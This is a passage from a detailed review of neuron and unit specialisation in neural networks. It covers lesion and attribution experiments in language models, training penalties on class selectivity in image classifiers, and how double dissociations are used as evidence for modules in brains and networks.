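Much of the damage also came from the choice of replacement. An activation from the altered problem pushes the model towards the wrong answer, an effect Li and Janson call spoofing. When Han and colleagues repeated the lesions in one model, Qwen2.5-32B, the loss within formal reasoning was 32.9 points with activations from the altered problem, 8.0 with each neuron's mean activation and 6.2 with zero. The corresponding losses for social reasoning were 5.6, 1.9 and 1.5 points.

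The smaller figures are in one way better evidence of specialisation. Replacing a neuron's activation with its value on the altered problem has no effect if the two values are the same, so the main experiment could have missed neurons that every task needs at a constant level, like unit D. Setting such neurons to zero would have harmed every task, but the other domains lost less than one point on average, while each domain's own tasks still lost more.

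These results are clearer than those of two studies that used response localisers, one by AlKhamissi and colleagues and one by Jamaa and colleagues, which found little evidence of units specialised for mathematics or social reasoning. The selection method may explain part of the difference, but Han and colleagues also used different units, mostly larger models, and tasks the models could already do well. Selecting neurons by response and by attribution in the same models, then testing both sets on the same tasks, would show how much the method matters.

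### Meaning, ability and format

Tasks in the same domain tend to share vocabulary, so their neurons might overlap because their prompts are about similar things. To check this, Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by prompt similarity and compared the groups with the four domains. They scored agreement on an index where 1 is perfect and about 0 is chance. Grouping by neuron overlap scored 0.78. They tried four measures of similarity in wording or meaning, and the best, which used a model that represents whole sentences, scored 0.39. Belonging to the same domain still predicted neuron overlap after they controlled for each measure, although the effect was weakest when they controlled for sentence meaning.

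Han and colleagues also ran the analysis on GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. It answered both versions correctly for 77% of the language pairs but for only 3% to 9% of the pairs in the other domains. The overlap within domains was 2.7 times the overlap between them, or 1.6 times without the language tasks. In the large models it was 3.5 to 5.9 times. They conclude that the separation depends on the model being able to do the tasks and is not a product of the prompts or the method.

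GPT-2 is a weak control for that purpose because it usually gave the same answer to both versions of a reasoning problem, so its neurons can't have carried much of the information that the attribution scores were meant to detect. A large model could still use the same neurons for two tasks because their prompts have the same layout, even if GPT-2 doesn't.

Prompt layout is a concern because seven of the nine physical tasks use a template that gives two solved examples before the problem, and three of the nine social tasks have a similar format. A neuron that helps the model choose between two labels from the examples could score highly on all of these tasks without being involved in physical or social reasoning. The measures of prompt similarity might not detect this, because they compare words and meanings rather than the steps needed to produce an answer.

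Layout can't explain all of the overlap, since sums written in digits and in words also relied on many of the same neurons. The existing data could show whether the social tasks with solved examples share more neurons with the physical tasks than with other social tasks. If they do, layout is partly responsible. Rewriting every task in several layouts would be a stronger test.

### How separate the domains are

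An overlap of 12.9% means two tasks in the same domain share about 23% of their selected neurons. This average includes tasks that are nearly the same. Three of the eight language tasks test agreement between a determiner and a noun ("these books"), and eight of the formal tasks are four kinds of sum, each written in digits and in words. Less similar tasks within a domain probably share fewer neurons than the average suggests.

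The separation also depends on the cut-off. When Han and colleagues selected the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1%, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% between them. Lesioning the top 5% in Qwen2.5-32B lowered performance by 43.0 points within a domain and by 16.6 points in other domains. Specialisation is therefore strongest among the highest-ranked neurons and weakens further down the ranking, with no clear boundary where one domain's neurons end.

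The four domains come from research on the human brain. Han and colleagues acknowledge that many of their tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner, so assigning them to brain networks is partly a hypothesis. They also set the grouping procedure to produce exactly four groups, so although the groups were close to the expected ones, the result can't show whether three or ten groups would describe the models better.

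Some abilities, such as pragmatic reasoning, span more than one domain. Pragmatic reasoning includes working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, so it involves both language and the speaker's state of mind. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports evidence that language models integrate pragmatic reasoning with reasoning about what other people think. Han and colleagues' language tasks cover grammar, word forms and word meanings, so they don't show whether pragmatic reasoning would fall within the language domain.

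Scoring neurons only at the last token narrows the result further, because it favours neurons involved in the final choice of a word. In "The keys on the table", a neuron might detect the plural at "keys" and pass that information on through attention, but this would not count towards its score, which uses only its activation at "table".

This may explain why the language neurons were so specific. Most of the reasoning problems are written in English, so a model that could no longer understand English should fail at them too. Yet disrupting the language neurons lowered scores in the other domains by less than half a point. These neurons probably help choose the correct form of the next word, while much of the processing needed to understand the question happens in other neurons, or in the same ones at earlier tokens.

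An example from Han and colleagues fits this interpretation, though it involves only one question put to one model. They asked Qwen2.5-32B how heat would affect a rubber band. When they set the top 5% of language neurons to zero, the model made grammatical errors but got the physics right. When they instead set the top 5% of physical-reasoning neurons to zero, it wrote grammatically but got the physics wrong.

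Lesioning one domain's neurons leaves performance in the other domains mostly intact. This is evidence that the groups are separately modifiable, but not that they are encapsulated, since two groups of neurons can exchange a lot of information and still differ in which tasks suffer most when they are lost. Han and colleagues suggest that language neurons in the early layers prepare the problem for reasoning neurons in later ones. They propose tracing this exchange in future work, which would also show how far each group is encapsulated.

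### Specialisation without an energy budget

Han and colleagues use their results to address the long-standing question of why neurons in the brain specialise. The brain uses roughly 20% of the body's energy, and it uses less when only a small share of its neurons are active at once. Reserving different neurons for different tasks is one way to keep that share small, so specialisation could have arisen because it saves energy.

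Language models are under no such pressure. An ordinary transformer does the same calculations whether a neuron's activation is large or zero, and its training doesn't penalise having many active neurons. If models specialise anyway, this kind of pressure can't be necessary for specialisation. That conclusion is sound, and the separate filters for faces and objects that Dobs and colleagues found in an image network already supported it. But energy use may still have contributed to specialisation in the brain, because specialisation can have different causes in different systems.

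Han and colleagues propose that specialisation in the models prevents interference. Predicting the next word near the end of a detective novel might require grammar, logic, an understanding of motives and a sense of whether a bullet could have come through a window. If the same neurons handled all of these at once, their signals could get mixed up. During training, an adjustment that improved the model's logic could also damage its understanding of motives.

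That explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't test it. To do so, researchers would need to vary how often training requires several abilities at once, then measure how far the neurons separate.

Han and colleagues also compare the resemblance between models and brains to convergent evolution, in which unrelated species such as bats and whales develop the same ability independently. However, the models learned from text that people wrote, which weakens the comparison. Mathematics, code and stories about people usually appear in different documents with different vocabularies, so the models could have learned the division from that text even if it isn't the best way to organise an intelligent system.

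### Shared parts and shared abilities

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2026), in *Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?*, looked for a simpler division. Formal tasks concern the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject. Functional tasks use language for something else, such as recalling a capital city or tracking which object is in which box.

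A circuit is a small part of a network that can perform a task almost by itself. A lesion shows whether the network needs certain parts, while a circuit test shows whether those parts are enough. In a circuit test, the researcher leaves the circuit's connections alone, gives everything outside it activations from an altered prompt, and checks whether the model still answers correctly.

Hanna and colleagues studied five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They ranked the connections between attention heads and the small networks in each layer by attribution, then added them to a circuit in that order until it recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. To reduce errors, they averaged the gradient over several points between the original and altered inputs. In the earlier example of a unit that cuts off 3B at 1, averaging over enough points would give B a score of 1, its true effect.

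They then compared the circuits in two ways. Overlap is the share of connections in common, calculated in the same way as for neurons. Cross-task performance is how much of the model's performance on one task the circuit for another task can recover:

| Median result | Two formal tasks | Two functional tasks | One task of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 15% | 11% | 11% |
| Cross-task performance | 11% | 14% | 1% or 5%, depending on the direction |

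Hanna and colleagues found no distinct network for formal language when they measured overlap between circuits, because two formal tasks shared hardly more connections than a formal task and a functional one. Grouping the tasks by cross-task performance gave a clearer division, with all the formal tasks together. The same grouping appeared when they built circuits from whole components or individual units instead of connections.

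They prefer cross-task performance because it gives more weight to the connections that matter most, whereas overlap counts every connection equally. Two circuits could share a few vital connections and differ in hundreds of minor ones. Even so, a median of 11% means a typical formal circuit recovers only about a ninth of the model's performance on another formal task, so the circuits are far from interchangeable, although the tasks have something in common.

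In the study by Han and colleagues, the overlap within domains was more than four times the overlap between domains, whereas here it was only slightly higher. One likely reason for the difference is the size of the parts, since Li and Subramani also found much more specialisation when they selected individual neurons than when they selected large components. But using smaller parts doesn't guarantee a division between domains. When Hanna and colleagues repeated their analysis with single coordinates of the components' outputs, they found little overlap between any tasks.

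The choice of tasks probably matters too. The two most similar tasks in the circuit study, naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country, had an overlap of 43%, far above the rest. Han and colleagues included many more near-duplicate tasks like these within their domains. They also selected a fixed 0.1% of neurons, while a circuit had to include enough connections to do the task, and some of those connections involve parts that many tasks need. Every circuit that Hanna and colleagues found used the small network in every layer.

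Hanna and colleagues also criticise the response localiser that AlKhamissi and colleagues used. They argue that it might select the few coordinates with unusually large activations, up to 20 times those of others in the same layer, just because they are large. The damage to language would then be weak evidence of specialisation. This criticism is only partly convincing, because ranking by t-value doesn't favour large activations as such. But if a few of these coordinates were among the selected units, they could still have caused much of the damage.

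### Chinese and English neurons in 17 models

A double dissociation requires two lesions with opposite effects. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* tested for one between Chinese and English in 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. The study used a different attribution score, which doesn't need pairs of prompts. It multiplied each neuron's activation by the gradient of the model's prediction error, took the absolute value and averaged over sentences. This roughly estimates the effect of setting the neuron to zero. The same calculation, applied to the four-unit network's score, would give D a value of 1, whereas comparing a face with an object gave it 0. A neuron can therefore rank highly because the model relies on its steady output.

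Only five of the 17 models showed a full double dissociation. The Chinese lesion harmed performance on Chinese more than on English in all 17, but the English lesion significantly harmed performance on English more in only those five.

The researchers also applied a less demanding test, which adds the two differences together. The total was significantly above zero in all 17 models, but this doesn't mean that each language had its own neurons. In Llama-3.1-70B, disabling the Chinese neurons raised the error on Chinese by 8.8 more than the error on English. Disabling the English neurons also raised the error on Chinese more, by 4.2. The second difference is therefore negative, but the total, 8.8 − 4.2 = 4.6, is still positive.

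One possible explanation is that the neurons most important for English also do general work that Chinese depends on. The study didn't test this, and it measured the damage on only 12 sentences per language. The result for Chinese was, however, stable across lesion sizes from 0.05% to 1% of neurons.

Most of the asymmetry disappeared when the researchers ranked neurons by response instead, so it may come from choosing them by attribution. A neuron can have a high attribution score for English because it is necessary for processing every language.

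## Training networks to be more or less selective

Lesion experiments show how far a trained network relies on its selective units, but not whether it had to learn such units. Training adjusts all the weights together, so removing selective units can impair performance even if the network could have learned the task without them. For example, zeroing units B and C ruins face recognition in the four-unit network, but a network with different weights might do the same task with units that respond to every picture.

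Leavitt and Morcos rewarded or penalised selectivity while training networks, then measured how well the networks classified new pictures.

### A penalty on selectivity

Training normally changes the weights to reduce the classification loss. Leavitt and Morcos added a second term:

total loss = classification loss − *α* × mean SI

SI is the class selectivity index, averaged over the units in each layer and then over the layers, so that layers with many units don't dominate. A negative *α* penalises selectivity and a positive *α* rewards it. If *α* is −1 and SI is 0.35, the penalty adds 0.35 to the loss. Reducing SI to 0.22 lowers the penalty by 0.13, so the total loss falls if the classification loss rises by less than that.

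They trained ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, and trained ResNet20 and a version of VGG16 on CIFAR-10. They trained 20 copies of each of these convolutional networks for every value of *α*. They did not apply the penalty to the output layer, because its units have to be selective for their classes.

| Network | Usual mean SI | Mean SI with penalty | Change in accuracy |
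|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 0.22 | +2.0 points (51.57% to 53.60%) |
| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | About 0.09 | None |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | About 0.01 | About −2 points |
| VGG16 | 0.35 | About 0.07 | −0.5 points |
| VGG16 | 0.35 | 0.03 | About −1 point |

All three networks could therefore lose most of their class selectivity with little or no drop in accuracy. Leavitt and Morcos also suggest that the usual amount of selectivity can limit a network's accuracy, but the evidence for this is weaker, since only ResNet18 improved. Many kinds of penalty improve accuracy on new pictures by making it harder for a network to memorise its training examples. Comparing this penalty with others of similar strength would show whether the gain came specifically from reducing selectivity.

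Rewarding selectivity had a much larger effect. ResNet18's accuracy fell significantly even at the smallest value tested, *α* = 0.1, and was about 25% at *α* = 5.

Leavitt and Morcos ruled out two simple explanations for this drop. The reward left many of ResNet20's units permanently silent, which could have reduced the network's capacity. When they retrained it with an activation function that lets a little of each negative sum through, every unit stayed active but accuracy still collapsed. The reward could also have raised SI by making units nearly silent, but when ResNet20's accuracy had already dropped by 5 points, most of its units still responded to over 80% of pictures.

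A likelier explanation is that classes share features. The edges and textures that early layers detect are useful for recognising almost anything, but a reward for class selectivity pushes the units that detect them to respond to one class instead. Leavitt and Morcos's results fit this explanation when they penalised or rewarded selectivity in only the first three layers. Lowering selectivity there helped ResNet18 and hardly affected ResNet20, while raising it harmed both immediately. Sharing can't be the whole explanation, because raising selectivity in only the last three layers also harmed both networks. Lowering it in those layers improved ResNet18's accuracy by less than half a point at best and reduced ResNet20's.

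### Whether the selectivity had only moved

A network could lower the penalty without becoming less selective overall by moving its selectivity from single units to combinations of units. Suppose one unit averages 5 for cats and 4 for dogs, and another is always 4. Their selectivity indices are 0.11 and 0. Subtracting the second from the first gives an average of 1 for cats and 0 for dogs, so the difference has an index of 1. The next layer can do this subtraction with two weights.

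Leavitt and Morcos checked for this in two ways. They first used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted sums of units in one network that best match weighted sums in another. If two networks contain the same information in different combinations of units, the distance between them is zero. Even copies trained in the same way differ somewhat, so they used the distance between penalised copies as a baseline. Penalised networks were further from ordinary networks than from one another at every penalty strength except the weakest one in ResNet18. The penalty had therefore done more than rearrange the same activations.

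A greater distance shows that the activations changed, but not that they became less selective. For the second check, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the set of weighted sums with the highest possible SI. This maximum fell as the penalty increased, so selectivity declined in combinations of units as well as in single units.

In the last two convolutional layers, however, the most selective combination of units was about as selective with the penalty as without it. This is unsurprising so close to the output, because the readout computes weighted sums of activations and can only separate classes if some weighted sum differs between them. The result suggests that networks can work without much class selectivity in their earlier layers, and without concentrating it in single units near the output.

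A network could also reduce the penalty by raising a unit's activation by the same amount for every picture. Like Unit 2 in the earlier comparison of measures, such a unit would have a low SI and still separate its classes well. The second check guards against this by subtracting each sum's lowest value before calculating SI. Leavitt and Morcos also found that the penalty lowered precision on each unit's most activating pictures. A constant increase couldn't cause that drop, because it leaves the pictures in the same order.

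### Selectivity in the first epoch

It is puzzling that networks learn so much class selectivity if they need so little. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, studied the course of training to find out why. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, on ImageNet for 90 epochs (passes through all the training pictures). The network has four successive stages of several layers each.

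Selectivity rose sharply in all four stages during the first epoch, after as few as 2,000 batches of 128 pictures, or about a fifth of the training set. It then fell quickly over the next few epochs in the first three stages and settled at a lower level, but stayed high in the last stage.

The researchers lesioned the network at different points in training, disabling more and more feature maps in order of selectivity. In the first and third stages, these lesions reduced accuracy by a larger share in the early epochs than later. The effect of random lesions hardly changed over time. Even in the early epochs, random lesions in the first three stages did more damage than lesions of the most selective units. The selective units mattered more than random ones only in the last stage, where this was true throughout training.

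Ranadive and colleagues then applied the selectivity penalty to the first three stages at different times, usually with *α* = −20. Networks penalised from the start had significantly lower accuracy than ordinary ones. Those penalised from epoch 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 onwards did almost as well as ordinary ones, so the first epoch was the critical one. ResNet18 and ResNet34 also did worse when penalised from the start than when penalised from epoch 5.

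This qualifies the earlier result. At *α* = −1, a penalty from the start also made little difference to ResNet-50, so a moderate reduction is harmless at any time. A severe reduction does harm at the start of training but almost none later. Leavitt and Morcos mostly kept their penalty constant throughout training, so some of the damage they saw at high strengths may have come from the first epoch. But they also penalised the last layers, which Ranadive and colleagues did not, and this could explain part of the difference.

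Ranadive and colleagues suggest that selectivity early in training gives the network a crude shortcut. At that point, activations in the first stage closely resembled those in the last, which suggests that the layers between changed them very little. A unit in an early layer that responded to one class could then influence the answer almost directly, helped by connections that carry activations past a layer unchanged. This route would have become less useful as the layers became more specialised, and the selectivity still found in the early layers would be left over from it. The timing fits this explanation, but the researchers present it as speculation.

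The penalty may also have harmed early training for reasons largely unrelated to selectivity. With a mean SI of 0.35, an *α* of −20 adds 7 to the loss. A network that guesses evenly among 1,000 classes has a classification loss of about 6.9, so the penalty could be as large as the classification loss in the first epoch. Rewarding selectivity in the first four epochs also harmed accuracy, and both interventions made the network overuse a few classes in its early answers, as one might expect from general disruption. An equally strong penalty on an unrelated property during the first epoch would be a useful control.

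When the researchers lifted the penalty after four epochs, the network caught up with an ordinary one by about epoch 20. With the penalty left on, it had still not caught up after 60 epochs. Early selectivity therefore seems to make learning faster and easier, but a network without it can still reach the same accuracy once the penalty is lifted.

### Needing selectivity and using it

Leavitt and Morcos conclude that class selectivity in single units is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance. This is compatible with lesion experiments in which selective units matter a great deal, because one network can depend on such units even if another could do the same task without them. The AlexNet that Zhou and colleagues studied relied on its bed unit to recognise youth hostels, but another AlexNet, trained with a penalty on selectivity, might recognise them just as well from many weakly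 selective units.

The penalty experiments are better evidence about whether recognising objects requires selective units in general, because they test what a network of a given design could learn. A lesion tests what one set of weights does, so lesions are needed to predict how a particular network will fail.

The penalty also acted on mean SI, which can be low even when a few units are highly selective. A layer of 100 units has a mean SI of 0.07 if every unit scores 0.07, or if seven units score 1 and the rest score 0. The results therefore show that widespread class selectivity is unnecessary, but a network might still need a few highly selective units. Reporting the distribution of SI across units in the penalised networks, and lesioning the most selective units, would help to settle this.

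In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos suggest that class selectivity in single units may be "a red herring" for understanding how networks function. Their experiments don't justify going that far, because the networks people want to understand are usually trained without a penalty on selectivity and may well use their selective units. The same paper proposes a fairer test of how much networks use these units. A researcher would disable single units selective for a feature such as curves, then separately remove a combination of units that is selective for curves. If removing the combination harmed recognition of round objects more, the network would rely more on the distributed signal.

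### Other kinds of selectivity and language models

Both sets of training experiments used convolutional image classifiers and studied selectivity for the classes that the network had to name. They used the same selectivity index, and the only other measure was precision. As of late 2026, no published experiment appears to have penalised or rewarded a transformer's selectivity for a category, such as sentences as opposed to non-words, and then measured what the model could still learn.

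The closest experiments concern monosemantic units, which respond to a single feature. Wang, Di and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Emergence*, scored a unit's activation *z* on each input by its squared distance from the unit's mean, divided by the variance:

score = (*z* − mean)² / variance.

While fine-tuning BERT, researchers suppressed the highest-scoring unit at each step. The average score on the GLUE language tasks rose from 79.6 to 80.2, or to 80.5 after they tuned the method's settings. An image transformer gained at most 0.3 percentage points.

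Wang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Towards Emergence*, extended this to the initial training of Pythia, a family of language models, at three sizes up to 2.8 billion parameters. They added a penalty on the top 2% of scores in two middle layers and trained for a tenth of the usual number of steps. Without worked examples in the prompt, the largest model's average accuracy on three sets of questions rose from 56.4% to 57.5%. For the model with 410 million parameters, switching off random units during training gave the same average as the penalty, 53.0%. On the hardest set, every model scored below the roughly 25% expected from guessing. These results are weak evidence that reducing selectivity helps.

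The score is also a poor substitute for a selectivity index. Its average over all inputs is close to 1 for every unit, because the variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The penalty therefore acts on unusually large deviations. A unit that responds only to French produces these, but so does a unit whose rare extreme activations have no common theme.

Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They trained Llama models to prefer better answers, with an added penalty for responding to different inputs with similar patterns of activation. On a test of avoiding toxic text, the share of acceptable answers rose from 44% to 56% for one Llama 2 model and from 30% to 43% for another, but only from 56% to 57% for a Llama 3 model. Moving signals from single units to combinations of units can leave the similarity between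 two patterns unchanged, so this experiment doesn't show whether selective units were responsible for the gains. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, describes whether to encourage monosemantic units as an unsettled question.

Selectivity for a feature may have different effects from selectivity for a class. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) reports that small networks could become much more monosemantic without losing performance, provided each input contained few features. A unit selective for a feature can help identify several classes, like the snow unit Bau and colleagues found, while a unit that responds only to ski resorts can help identify only that class. This could explain why rewarding class selectivity was so harmful.

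Part of the case for suppressing monosemantic units was that they seemed to decline as models grew. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) studied language models with up to 30 billion parameters and vision models with up to 5 billion. They found that units with matching responses in separately trained models became more selective in larger models, while the others remained less selective. The number of these shared units grew roughly as the total number of units raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7, so doubling the total added about 40% to 60% more of them. Average selectivity can therefore fall even as a growing group of units becomes more selective. The study shows that large models reliably learn such units, but because it did not alter the models' training, it does not show whether the models depend on them.

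## Whether separate deficits prove separate modules

Prince and colleagues found that disabling the face units of an image network harms some abilities much more than others, and Han and colleagues found the same for the language neurons of a language model. Neuropsychologists have long treated similar patterns in patients with brain damage as evidence that the mind has separate modules. Other researchers have applied this reasoning to artificial networks and a computer chip to compare its conclusions with what they knew about each system's structure.

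### From one deficit to two

An injury may leave a patient unable to tell objects apart by sight but still able to do so by touch, a pattern called a single dissociation. The damaged part of the brain may deal only with vision, or it may deal with both senses but be needed more for the visual task. Davies, in *Double Dissociation* (2010), repeats the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice's example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. The patient probably hasn't lost a module for rare words, because rare words are harder to read.

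If an injury impairs a patient's vision but spares touch, the visual task may just be harder. In 1955, Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed looking for another patient whose injury has the opposite effect. Finding one would rule out difficulty alone as the explanation, and the two patients together would form a double dissociation. The natural explanation would then be that each injury damaged something that one task needs and the other doesn't.

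Shallice showed in 1988 that a single part can still produce opposite deficits if the patients have different amounts of damage. Imagine that two tasks depend on the same part of the brain. Task 1 withstands light damage and then collapses, while task 2 declines steadily:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No damage | 100% | 100% |
| Patient A, light damage | 95% | 70% |
| Patient B, heavy damage | 10% | 40% |

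A sound double dissociation needs patient A to do better than patient B on task 1, and B to do better than A on task 2. Different amounts of damage to a single part can't produce that pattern, provided that damage never improves performance. In networks it sometimes does, as when one of Meyes and colleagues' lesions raised accuracy on fives. If A is better at task 1 than at task 2, and B is better at task 2 than at task 1, but A does better than B on both, then different amounts of damage to one part are enough to explain the results. The equivalent precaution in a network study is to compare the two lesions with each other on each task.

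The inference also rests on assumptions about what damage does. One that Davies describes, subtractivity, is that an injury can remove or impair components but can't add new ones. Researchers who lesion a trained network and test it immediately can be confident of this, because the remaining weights are unchanged. But patients usually have time to relearn. Welbourne and Lambon Ralph damaged a network that reads single words and at first found only small differences between kinds of word. Retraining turned these into a strong dissociation, so part of a patient's pattern of deficits may come from recovery rather than the injury.

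Another assumption, universality, is that all healthy people have the same mental components. Neuropsychologists need it because the two deficits occur in different people. A network researcher can make both lesions in copies of one trained network, so they need universality only to generalise to networks with other weights.

In 1994, Martha Farah identified a further assumption, which she called locality. *Functional localization and double dissociations* (Medler, Dawson and Kingstone, 2005) describes it as the idea that the mind consists of separable subsystems that interact little, so damage to one doesn't disrupt processing in the others. Farah obtained double dissociations from networks whose parts interacted freely. Double dissociations are therefore poor evidence of encapsulation, the limited exchange of information that Fodor considered central to a module. But Medler and colleagues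 point out that the parts of Farah's networks did have different functions, either because she explicitly assumed them or because of how she wired the networks.

### The best case for the inference

Davies argues that critics have attacked a claim few neuropsychologists make, that a double dissociation logically proves there are separate modules. No scientific evidence proves an explanatory theory in that sense. A double dissociation supports separate modules when they explain the deficits better than the available alternatives do.

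Two patients with memory problems show how separate deficits can help decide between theories. In the 1960s, the leading theory held that information could reach long-term memory only through short-term memory. Patient HM, who had lost parts of both temporal lobes in surgery, could repeat six digits but couldn't commit new events to long-term memory. That fitted the theory, since the surgery could have damaged only the later stage. Patient KF, who had a head injury, could recall only the first of two digits but learned new material normally. The leading theory ruled this out, so KF's results favoured theories with another route into long-term memory.

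KF's deficit was persuasive because it contradicted a specific theory, and it would have done so even without HM's case. More generally, Chater points out that even a single dissociation can be strong evidence if whole classes of model can't reproduce it. The same is true of networks, where a lesion result is most useful when the researcher has said in advance which account of the network it would rule out.

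However, a double dissociation can also occur without fully separate modules. Two tasks may use overlapping systems that share most of their components. They may also use the same two components in different proportions, so that damage to one mainly harms task 1 and damage to the other mainly harms task 2. Or there may be no components at all. Shallice's example is a pair of patients with blind spots in different places, one 9 degrees from the centre of gaze and the other 15 degrees. Each can see where the other can't, but nobody would say that the brain has a module for each angle. The shared feature space that Prince and colleagues propose for image networks is a similar case.

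Neuroscientists still disagree about how strong the evidence from patients is. In *Reply*, Lugtmeijer, de Haan and Scholte (2025) defend their study of 307 stroke patients, which they regard as evidence against modules for visual features such as colour and motion. Area MT is the brain area that researchers most often call a motion module. Only four of the nine patients with damage to MT had trouble perceiving motion, and 21 of the 25 patients with motion deficits had no damage there. Joseph Griffis and Aaron Boes had objected that a lack of statistical significance isn't evidence against modules. Lugtmeijer and colleagues reply that damage to an essential module should nearly always cause deficits.

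Their figures count against the claim that MT is essential, but they are compatible with specialisation, because a part of the brain can matter more for motion than most other parts without being indispensable. If all 307 patients took the motion test, 44% of those with MT damage had a motion deficit, compared with about 7% of the rest. That comparison is rough, because only nine patients had MT damage, and people with large strokes are more likely both to have damage in MT and to do badly on tests.

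### Opposite deficits in one reading network

The best-known challenge to the inference came from David Plaut, who in 1995 reported a double dissociation in a network that he considered to have no modules. The dissociation concerned deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which people make errors of meaning, such as reading "forest" as "tree". Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005) describes two patients with opposite difficulties. CAV could read 55% of abstract words but 36% of concrete ones, while PW could read 67% of concrete words but 13% of abstract ones. Each patient did better than the other on one kind of word, so different amounts of damage to a single part can't easily explain the results.

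Plaut used a network from *Deep dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993). It has 32 units for the letters of a word, 98 for features of its meaning and 61 for its sounds. A layer of ten hidden units connects letters to meaning, and another connects meaning to sounds. Ten "clean-up" units exchange signals with the meaning units over several steps, which moves a rough or incomplete pattern of meaning towards the pattern for a word the network has learned. The network learned 40 words, and the abstract ones had fewer features of meaning than the concrete ones.

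Cutting connections between the letters and the first hidden layer mainly harmed abstract words, while cutting connections to the clean-up units mainly harmed concrete words. The difference in the number of features explains both results. A concrete word has many features that tend to occur together, so the clean-up units can restore its meaning even when the signal from the letters is poor. An abstract word has few features and depends more on a good signal from the letters. Because concrete words benefit more from clean-up, they lose more when it fails.

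No part of the network is reserved for concrete words or for abstract words, since every word uses both pathways. But the pathways have different functions, so damaging one has different effects from damaging the other. Bullinaria therefore sees the disagreement with Plaut as being about whether to call the pathways modules, and suggests that researchers might do better to avoid the word.

Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, note that random damage to either of Plaut's pathways could produce either deficit, although damage to each pathway produced one deficit more often than the other. They built a simpler network in which 51 letter units were connected directly to 113 meaning units, and the meaning units were connected to one another. They trained ten versions on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words, made ten copies of each trained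 network, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random.

Damage to the connections between letters and meaning usually impaired performance on abstract words more, but at every level of damage some copies of the network did worse on concrete words. Damage to the connections among the meaning units had a disproportionate effect only on concrete words. Malharin and colleagues conclude that damage to a single set of connections can produce a double dissociation.

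However, they could count a copy as showing a dissociation even if its two scores differed only slightly. They measured errors by the distance between the network's output and the correct pattern of meaning. If damage silenced every meaning unit, this distance would be larger for concrete words because they have more features, which could have contributed to the concrete deficits. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, argue that apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism are just the two ends of a bell curve. Researchers who published only their most striking cases would be reporting those extremes. Network researchers can easily average over many random lesions, which removes most of this risk.

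Bullinaria adds that many early examples came from networks so small that one hidden unit could act like a module. In a network with 30 hidden units, the signal from one unit to an output was often larger than the sum of all the signals to that output, because the signals partly cancelled each other out. Removing such a unit could change answers almost arbitrarily. This was rare with 100 hidden units. Bullinaria and Chater had found that the double dissociations disappeared in networks large enough to spread the work over many units, and that items following a regular pattern withstood damage better than exceptions.

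A larger network doesn't always prevent the problem. Items that are common in training also withstand damage better, and Bullinaria reports that damage spread throughout a network without modules can produce a strong double dissociation between common exceptions and rare regular items. Faces and objects may differ both in how often they appear in a network's training pictures and in how consistent their examples are. A researcher who finds opposite deficits should therefore check whether the deficits persist when the two categories are matched on both.

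### Comparing deficits with what the units do

Medler and colleagues tested how well deficits reveal the functions that units have learned. In their first task, networks had to copy a string of eight binary digits, except that they had to flip the last three digits if the first four were all 0 or all 1. They trained 20 networks, each with 16 hidden units, and disabled each hidden unit in turn. On average, about five of the 16 lesions harmed performance more on the exceptions, about four harmed it more on the ordinary strings, and the rest harmed both about equally or did no harm.

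In the network they describe in detail, these deficits matched the units' responses well. Ten units each encoded a single digit of the input. Disabling any one of nine of these units mainly harmed performance on the ordinary strings, while disabling the tenth harmed performance on neither kind of string more than the other. Three other units responded to the exceptions, and disabling them mainly harmed performance on the exceptions. The remaining three had no clear pattern of responses, and disabling them had little or no effect.

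The match was worse in a network with nine hidden units that learned to solve logic problems built from "if … then", "or" and "not both". Without unit H5, the network could no longer solve "if … then" problems but made no errors on the others. Without unit H6, it failed the "not both" problems and solved the rest perfectly. This clear double dissociation suggests that each unit dealt with one kind of problem. The units' activations confirmed this for H6, but H5 responded specifically to "not both" as well as to "if … then".

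Medler and colleagues conclude that the deficits alone would have given the wrong picture of the network's structure. But they inferred that structure from activations, which show what H5 responded to rather than what the network needed it for. H5's response to "not both" problems may have been redundant or unused. The lesion and recording results are therefore compatible, since the network needed H5 only for "if … then" problems but H5 also responded to others. Because of that broader response, H5 would fail a strict test of domain specificity, even though lesioning it caused a perfectly selective deficit.

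They also conclude that a network without strict modules can produce a double dissociation, but only if its parts are specialised to some degree. This fits Plaut's network, which has two pathways, better than it fits Bullinaria's networks, where damage spread throughout the system was enough to produce the dissociation.

### A chip with no Donkey Kong transistor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to a system that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor. Early home computers used this processor, and an Atari games console used a nearly identical version. They simulated all of the 6502's 3,510 transistors and treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours. They then removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start.

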